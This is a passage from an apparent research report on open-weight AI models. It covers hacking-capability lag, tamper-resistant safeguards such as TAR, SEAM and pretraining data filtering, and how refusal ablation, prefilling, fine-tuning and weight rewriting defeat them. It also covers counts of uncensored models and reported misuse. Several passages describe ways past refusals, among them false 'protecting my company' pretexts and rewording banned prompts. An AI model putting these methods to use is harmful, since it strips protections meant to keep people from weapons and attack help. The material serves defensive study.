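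The study covers only two models, and the same publisher altered both, so the effect may be specific to that publisher's procedure. The study also provides little direct evidence about misuse. An attacker whose AI agent is too optimistic might waste effort on plans that won't work, or might persist long enough to succeed, and nobody has tested which is more likely.

### How far open models trail closed ones at hacking

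Removing refusals can only release abilities a model already has, so the danger depends on how close open-weight models are to the best closed ones. AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates. In July 2026 it put the lag for hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

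The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalled because it couldn't manage the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

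AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. Refusals hardly affected the results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The test networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier to attack than a well-protected company's network.

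Other estimates are similar. CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models, and Barry, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, placed it six to seven months behind.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, July 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

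Lower prices partly make up for the lag. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts help only if the weaker model has some chance of succeeding and failed attempts don't alert the target.

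In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December, one had exceeded it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new networks with stronger defences. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so it again lagged the closed model by about four or five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

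Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how much difference this made without a version that lacks the curbs, but the model's remaining abilities still matched those of one of the strongest closed models from five months earlier.

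## Tests of defences built into the weights

Ordinary refusal training gives an open-weight model little protection against someone who can change its weights, so researchers have tried two stronger approaches. One is to train the model to keep refusing after its weights are changed. The other is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of it if the refusals are removed.

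### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a prominent method of the first kind, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats four steps many times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy briefly on harmful data, as an attacker would.
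2. Measure how far the attack succeeded.
3. Find the small change that would make the attacked copy safer, and apply that change to the original model.
4. Adjust the original so that it still predicts ordinary text well and processes it much as before.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of *H*(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *R*(θ)

*H* measures how harmful the model is after an attack, averaged over a set of simulated attacks. *R* measures how much ability the model has lost, and the two λs set how much each term counts. Without *R*, a developer could score well by replacing the model's weights with random numbers, which would make it hard to make harmful but also useless.

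The choice of *H* matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, it learned to make them rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its predictions widely over the possible next words, and this eventually held off the simulated attacker for the whole attack. For refusals, they rewarded the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

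Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method against up to 26 attacks and reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They considered only attackers who fine-tune the model and who would not spend a large fraction of the cost of pretraining.

Later tests suggest that much of this resistance comes from damage to the model. Hossain and colleagues had found that the TAR model kept more of its refusals than the undefended one but lost over half its score on a general knowledge test. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) checked 11 models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each check they multiplied a model's error rate on hazardous biology questions by its accuracy on general questions, so a model scored well only if it did badly on the hazardous questions and well on the general ones.

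The TAR model came last with an overall score of 0.145, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama model of the same size. Its average error rate on the hazardous questions was 91.7%. Random guessing among four options would give an error rate of 75%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. The test used only 100 questions per benchmark, which makes small differences between models unreliable, but TAR's overall score was less than half that of the undefended model.

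A second defence, SEAM, is meant to make a model worse at everything else when an attacker fine-tunes it to be more harmful. Fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the model's errors on the training data. SEAM trains the model so that the direction for harmful data points away from the direction for ordinary data. AntiDote, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, extends TAR's idea by training a second network to produce harmful changes to the weights, so the simulated attacker can learn too.

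### Simpler attacks on defended models

TAR and SEAM both assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning is often unnecessary, because an attacker only has to get past the refusals. They applied each defence to Llama 3.1 8B and then tried a generic prefilled opening and refusal ablation, neither of which involves training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered in each of two sets.

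| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

Kuo and colleagues report that, across all their models and request sets, these attacks raised success rates against defended models from under 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% was for a 1-billion-parameter model with TAR, and the 96% was for the 8-billion-parameter model with SEAM. One starting rate was above 10%, because the TAR model answered 29% of requests in a third set, HarmBench, before any attack.

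SEAM gave almost no protection against refusal ablation. TAR gave more, but it also reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68% to 47%, so some of the apparent safety may again come from lost ability. TAR's advantage was also unstable. In a separate experiment on the same base model, refusal ablation succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests despite TAR, compared with 26% in the first. The paper also gives two different results for the full attack on TAR with HarmBench, 33% in one place and 77% in another.

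Letting the attacker try 96 variants of refusal ablation on each request inflates these rates, but ten variants chosen in advance using other requests still achieved about 85% of the full rate on average. With one variant, the SEAM model answered 58% of BeaverTails requests, but the TAR model answered only 6%, barely more than with no attack. The table may therefore understate how hard it would have been to make a single altered copy of the TAR model to share.

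Kuo and colleagues also tried simulating refusal ablation during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, this method reduced ablation's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Combining the method with TAR on Llama 3.1 8B gave the best overall protection of any defence they tested, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of requests and refusal ablation on 67%.

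*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), found similar weaknesses in three other models: Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary release; SafeLM-1.7B, which had received safety training during pretraining; and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. The researchers combined malicious standing instructions with prefilling, and separately used refusal ablation. Both methods substantially increased the rate of harmful replies. Safety training during pretraining is therefore not enough by itself to make refusals robust.

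### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of training

Removing a model's refusals cannot reveal knowledge it never learned. An attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it, whereas a few examples can be enough to restore knowledge that was only suppressed. Jain and colleagues showed this difference on a small scale with their story-writing models.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models from scratch, which let them compare models that differed mainly in whether the training data had been filtered. The filter first picked out documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, such as names associated with dangerous pathogens. More than 90% of documents passed this check without further review. A small language model trained on labelled examples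 could then classify the rest, to remove a paper on enhancing a virus, for example, but keep a medical leaflet. This second stage took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining data. A milder version used the second stage only for the last part of training, which focuses on high-quality and specialised text. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens in all.

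O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological weapons. The questions are mostly harmless, but someone who can answer them probably knows some of what a weapon-maker would need. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on general tests showed no visible loss.

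The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best defences added after pretraining. One such defence was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text alone quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This is good evidence that the two defences work differently, because training on unrelated text can disrupt a mechanism that hides knowledge but can't teach a model facts it never learned.

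Filtering made the knowledge slower to acquire, but it does not stop a model from learning biology later. Casper therefore overstated the result when he said, in the University of Oxford's 2025 announcement of the study, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

### How much protection 10,000 steps gives

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per chip-hour, the rate in Anthropic's GLM-5.3 estimate. It used 300 million tokens, only about one for every 1,800 the model was trained on. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more.

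They argue that the real obstacle is the data. Their attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, whose creators reported spending over $200,000 on it and the related tests. An attacker assembling a similar collection might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help, and dangerous material would be harder to gather than these relatively harmless stand-ins. This is plausible for biological weapons, but nobody has measured how good the data has to be. The obstacle also protects a model only until one capable group overcomes it, since that group can publish the retrained weights for everyone else.

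An attacker can also supply the missing information in the prompt, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences, alone or together, stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

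O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it directly, so the model may add little. But someone who can read a paper may not know which papers matter or how to combine them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and suggest that the same may be true of language models. If so, a filtered model with a web browser would still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

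O'Brien and colleagues also tested only one size of model and did not train it to hold conversations or use tools. They stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original biology test, so even that model had far less knowledge than a leading open-weight release. Multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence of how much practical help a model can give, for the same reasons that limit Dombrowski and colleagues' safety-gap scores.

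Filtering that works in a 6.9-billion-parameter model will not necessarily work in a large commercial one. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology content out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, yet a version altered by Wallace and colleagues scored close to o3 on biology tests. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering did not work, and suspect that the details of the filter matter, though developers rarely publish them. The altered gpt-oss could also use a web browser, so its scores may partly reflect information it looked up.

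### Knowledge that is hard to remove

Filtering works best on facts that appear in a small, recognisable part of the training data, and seems to work poorly on general tendencies. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge, and that it may need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise it. Filtering cannot replace refusal training for harms of this kind.

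Many dangerous facts are also useful. The strictest filter discarded about one document in twelve, including some that would help a doctor or a vaccine researcher. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise good documents, so removing whole documents also discards useful text. Filtering individual tokens could keep more of that text, but it doesn't help when the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous.

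Hacking is the hardest case for these defences because a defender has to understand how an attack works to prevent it, and a model that is good at programming has already learned much of what an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. Models can also gain hacking skills after pretraining, as GLM-5.3 did.

Two newer studies suggest that developers could make missing knowledge harder to restore:

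- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and no worse at others, and the effect was larger in the larger models.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with steps during pretraining that actively push the model away from the unwanted knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model on medical text, a 1-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as after filtering alone.

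The protein study's results on scale are encouraging, because a defence that weakened as models grew would be of little use. But its largest model is smaller than those of O'Brien and colleagues, and protein models are very different from chatbots. Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine because it was a convenient test subject, but no developer of a general-purpose model would want to remove medical knowledge.

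### A challenge to the filtering result

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* may have little to do with missing knowledge. The same model can be expressed with different sets of weights, and some are much easier to fine-tune than others.

Suppose part of a network multiplies two weights, *a* and *b*, and only their product affects its output. The pairs (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) both give 6, so the two models behave identically. But a small step of ordinary fine-tuning changes the product by an amount proportional to

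*a*² + *b*²

which is 13 for the first pair and about 400 for the second. The same training step therefore has about 31 times the effect on the second model. An attacker can switch from one form to the other before fine-tuning, at almost no cost and without any new data.

Rosati and colleagues made an equivalent change to the actual *Deep Ignorance* models, then trained them on biology questions for 293 steps. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

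| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights closed the gap on the training questions and more than half of the gap on new ones. Rosati and colleagues also rewrote the unfiltered model's weights to make it learn more slowly, and its accuracy on new questions fell to 42.7%, below the filtered model's. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance after accounting for how the weights are written.

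This conclusion is stronger than the results support. Accuracy on the training questions partly measures memorisation. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, although that difference could be chance with only three runs. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues used, and it trained on test questions instead of scientific papers. An attacker could simply reverse the slowdown in the unfiltered model.

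The experiment does show that a count of training steps is a poor measure of security. If an attacker can easily make each step more effective, a model that resists 10,000 ordinary steps might resist far fewer of the improved ones. The same objection could apply to the figures for *DETER*, which measure resistance by the amount of fine-tuning data. Filtering still has an advantage that doesn't depend on training speed, because the attacker has to obtain the data.

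### Claimed and tested resistance

Outside researchers usually find that a defence resists much less tampering than its developers reported. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best resist only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens.

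Part of this gap may come from different units. A training step usually processes several examples at once, so 300 steps with 16 examples each use 4,800 examples. A claim of "thousands of examples" and a finding of "several hundred steps" can therefore describe the same amount of training.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how people choose attacks. Researchers who build a defence tend to improve it until it beats the attacks they have in mind. Tamirisa and colleagues did add attacks that had broken earlier versions of TAR, but an outsider can still try different data, training settings or methods. Kuo and colleagues needed only well-known methods.

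The 10,000-step result for filtering is also a claim by the defence's own developers. Two of them, Casper and O'Brien, are listed first and second on the paper that warns about such claims. Rosati and colleagues have now run an outside test, though it was short.

An attacker will choose the cheapest method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence raises the cost of fine-tuning from $5 to $5,000 but leaves refusal ablation at $5. An evaluator who tested only fine-tuning would report a thousandfold improvement, but an attacker could still defeat the model for $5.

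Casper and colleagues recommend testing many more kinds of tampering, including pruning (deleting parts of the network), merging models and compressing their weights. Researchers have not yet tried these systematically against defences designed to resist tampering. They also want standard tests that report several measures of what an attack requires, such as computing, data and human effort, because a defence can look strong on one measure and weak on another. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing prompts, internal activity and weights separately before release. This would show a developer which kind of access defeats the model first.

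Checking safety and ability throughout an attack, as Dahlgren and Muhamed do, would also help. A model that fails after 400 steps is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, but a test run only at the end would give the same result for both. Few developers currently do any of this before release. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before releasing it.

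## Observation: altered models in circulation and their recorded misuse

Anyone can upload an altered copy of an open-weight model to a sharing site, under any name and description. Hugging Face is the largest of these sites, and all available counts of altered models come from searching it.

### How many there are

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with one of three labels that mean someone has removed the safeguards. In May, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, counted over 6,000 models altered by refusal ablation alone, up from about 600 in 2024.

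Two academic surveys searched more widely. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, looked for 18 terms in models' names, tags and descriptions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find models whose descriptions reveal little. They gathered 17,104 candidates, recorded each one's parent model and training data, and trained a classifier on these relationships. The classifier will probably mark a model as uncensored if its parent is uncensored and it was trained on a dataset of harmful answers, even if its description is uninformative.

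| Count | Date | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models that probably lack safeguards, judging by descriptions and ancestry | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text-generating models that match any of 18 terms | 8,608 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models labelled as altered by refusal ablation | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | over 6,500 |

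The numbers fall over time only because the later counts use narrower definitions. For instance, one of Sokhansanj's terms was "roleplay", which describes a use and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone removed a model's refusals. The rise from 600 to 6,000 is better evidence of a trend because it concerns a single method. NPR connects the increase with new tools that automate refusal ablation and can sometimes finish it within minutes.

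Most of these models are compressed copies of others. Lin and colleagues found 8,647 compressed versions among their 11,598 models, or about three-quarters. These copies add little variety, but they store each weight less precisely, so they can run on cheaper computers. More than half of the models in Sokhansanj's survey came in a format designed for consumer hardware, and the most common size was about 8 billion parameters. A typical altered model in 2025 was therefore far smaller and weaker than GLM-5.3.

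### What labels and download counts miss

A model's label reflects what its uploader wrote. Lin and colleagues tested plain keyword matching and their own method on models they had already classified. Keyword matching was right 74% of the time, and their method was right 99% of the time. But they had classified those models mainly from uploaders' descriptions, so the 99% mostly measures agreement with those descriptions.

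Both surveys also tested how some of the models behaved. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 originals. The altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the originals with 19.2%. Lin and colleagues tested 84 models from their uncensored group and 22 from their censored group. They found no refusal phrase in 69.3% of the uncensored group's replies and 23.1% of the censored group's. Souly and colleagues showed that this measure can badly overstate compliance, but the gap is large in both surveys. The labels are informative on average, though an individual altered model may still refuse requests.

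According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, removing refusals from models near the frontier is also an uncertain process that in many cases makes them perform worse.

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which comes to about 179 million in total. This total can't be used to measure demand for altered models because it includes original releases. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, an original release from the French company Mistral. Seven original releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total. Their developers gave them little or no safety training, so they are unfiltered in one sense, but nobody had altered them.

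Sokhansanj's total is 43.1 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model. The total counts downloads rather than people, so a user who rents a new machine each week and downloads the same model each time inflates it. It also misses some downloads, because Hugging Face gave no figure for 837 of the 8,608 models, and copies passed between friends aren't counted. Lin and colleagues also found 3,826 of their models on at least one of five other sites.

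Downloads are concentrated among a few accounts, which may be the most useful finding about them. Sokhansanj found 1,303 accounts offering these models, but five accounted for 60.6% of the downloads and 20 for 85.8%.

### Hugging Face's policy and the model it removed

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But as Stokel-Walker points out, someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for any of those purposes.

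In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had openly marketed for offensive hacking. In November, the same uploader was still offering another altered GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted some conditions, and said this one refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. That figure is plausible, since Anthropic's own altered copy refused 2% to 12%. Models other people advertised for cyberattacks were also still available, including one whose makers said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

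The removal probably made little difference to what a user could obtain. A rule about purpose mainly affects how people describe their models, because an uploader can publish the same weights again with a blander description.

Lin and colleagues read the policy more strictly, treating any uncensored upload as a violation. They found that only 1,916 of the models they studied (16.5%) carried a notice that the content was not for all audiences, and that moderators relied on users to report problems. They want the company to search for such models itself. Since 20 accounts supply most of the downloads, acting against a few uploaders could reduce casual use quickly, at least until they opened new accounts or moved elsewhere. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that he was already preparing for Hugging Face to take such models down.

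The decision now also involves Nvidia, which has bought Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, according to an October 2026 article on newsroomamerica.com.

### Is an altered model a harmful product?

The same tool developer says that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". He compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use, and objects to a very small number of companies deciding which questions are acceptable. He argues that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, they would keep their power permanently. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, also sees preventing concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models. Her argument is for publishing weights, though, so someone could accept it and still object to a site that distributes copies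 with refusals removed.

Altered models have practical uses too. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the models help with security research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, said police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. SC Media, a security trade publication, reports that one company sells access to altered models so that defenders can imitate attackers without the models refusing.

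Some evidence of harmless use comes from Lin and colleagues, who found 229 free applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that ran on uncensored models. Most were private assistants for ordinary tasks such as processing documents. The researchers classed 14 as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. But criminals have little reason to publish their code, so this sample would miss most of their applications.

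Critics are more concerned about how easily the models spread. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering the altered model to everyone. How much sharing matters depends on the model's size. An automated tool on a $400 laptop can remove a small model's safeguards, so taking down the shared copy does little to protect the public. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to alter GLM-5.3, and an amateur might fail however much they spent. A shared copy of a model that size therefore removes an obstacle, though few amateurs could run it at home.

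Hunter worries about the tone of altered models' answers as well as their content. In demonstrations, he saw these models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful encouragement, which he fears could push an isolated person further. This is one observer's impression, but it is compatible with Fafuła's finding that two altered models made more optimistic predictions.

Members of the US House of Representatives attended one of these demonstrations in April 2026. One of them, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that the software was available on "kind of the black market". NPR noted that the sites offering it are public and legal. Andy Arditi, whose research underlies refusal ablation, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether such models should be on Hugging Face.

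### Confirmed use, and what people claim or advertise

The firmest official finding about criminal use is that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). So in at least one kind of crime, offenders favour models they can alter and run themselves. The finding may not apply to language models, because image generators tend to be much smaller and people more often run them at home.

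The best evidence that people use uncensored versions of language models comes from Lin and colleagues' study of commercial websites. They started with 188 sites that appeared to offer uncensored text generation and identified the models behind 65. Of these, 52 used at least one open-weight model that the researchers classed as uncensored. They confirmed 30 of the 52 by watching the sites' network traffic and the rest from settings pages and users' discussions.

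Sexual role-play was the main business, offered by 37 of the 52 sites. One of them had more than 14,000 active users and reportedly hosted role-play prompts about child sexual abuse. The site had banned such prompts, but the researchers found users rewording them to get around the ban. Ten sites offered help with hacking or malicious code. The findings confirm that these services existed and show what they ran on, but not that any customer attacked anyone. Across all 52 sites, 37 also let customers choose a closed model or one with its safeguards intact, so their operators didn't rely on uncensored models alone.

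Advertising in criminal markets is weaker evidence. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty promoted a product, and the other 12 came from experienced users explaining how to build one. Sellers can claim anything about what a product runs on or what it can do, and a listing doesn't show that anyone bought the product.

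Forum talk has the same weakness. Soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some said it was enough to claim they were protecting their own company, which is similar to the false pretexts Anthropic later found effective against GLM-5.3. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the discussions to Axios, added that much of the AI-generated malware researchers had found in real use wasn't very good. He thought criminals wanted to use AI on a large scale but mostly lacked the skill.

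NPR calls the evidence anecdotal, and most of its examples are self-reported. Someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive would destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted an AI model to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing refusals. Several people on X said they had made pornography with altered models. Making pornography isn't necessarily a crime, and nobody has shown that the chat room and forum posts led to harm.

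### Comparison with closed models

People misuse closed models as well. NPR reports that popular chatbots have helped people plan mass violence and produce sexual deepfakes of children despite their safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, opens with the previous month's revelation that Claude had been used in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate an intrusion in which, according to Axios, OpenAI's closed models were on the attacking side.

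It would be a mistake to conclude from such cases that criminals prefer closed models. The number of cases on record is roughly

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that someone detects and reports each one

The provider of a closed model can see its customers' conversations, but nobody is in that position with a self-hosted one. In an invented example, closed models have 200 serious cases a year, a quarter of which become public, while self-hosted models have 1,000, of which 2% become public. The record would then show 50 cases for closed models and 20 for self-hosted ones, even though self-hosted models had five times as many. The true numbers are unknown, and closed models could just as easily have more cases.

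An attacker can also use an uncensored model together with a closed one. Sokhansanj describes a demonstration in which researchers had an uncensored model write basic ransomware, then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. If a criminal did this, the closed model's provider might detect the second step without knowing about the first, and the case would probably be recorded as misuse of a closed model.

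### Lambert's argument about GLM-5.3

In April 2026, commentators warned of disaster if criminals got a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3, whose weights became public on 28 August, came close to that level, so both sides of the debate could test the warning.

On 6 October, a week after Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's warning about the model, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that those who feared open-weight models had in effect predicted unprecedented harm to computer infrastructure, and that they were likely to be wrong. He thought that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the leak would have caused more security incidents but no sudden break with the past.

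He returned to the subject on 30 October, after a rush of disclosures of serious software flaws that some people were calling "Black October". In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he writes that he largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also stresses that finding a flaw is a long way from causing harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page.

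However, an attack that used a self-hosted model may never be traced to it. The prompts stay on the attacker's machine, and investigators may not be able to tell from the finished code which model wrote it. They might find out if they seized the computer or the attacker talked, but that could take months or years, and Lambert was writing less than six weeks after the release.

If each serious attack that used GLM-5.3 independently had a 10% chance of being publicly linked to the model by then, the chance that none of *n* attacks would be linked is 0.9ⁿ. That is 59% for five attacks and 4% for 30. The 10% is invented, and at 1% the chance that none of 30 attacks would be linked rises to 74%. The lack of attributed attacks is therefore some evidence against a large number of attacks, but almost none against a small number.

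But Lambert's main claim survives this objection better than the narrower claim about attribution. If hackers had crippled hospitals or power grids on a new scale, the public would have noticed, even without knowing which model was responsible. The attribution problem does prevent any confident estimate of GLM-5.3's share in smaller or more ordinary crimes, and of whether that share is growing.

It also makes October's events hard to interpret. Reported flaws may surge because attackers are finding more of them or because defenders are, and either group could be using open or closed models. Lambert mentions the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which was first reported as he was writing, but cautions that the industry has a long history of such thefts. The Record reported in November 2026 that the FBI had blamed North Korea, but that doesn't establish which AI models, if any,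 the thieves used.
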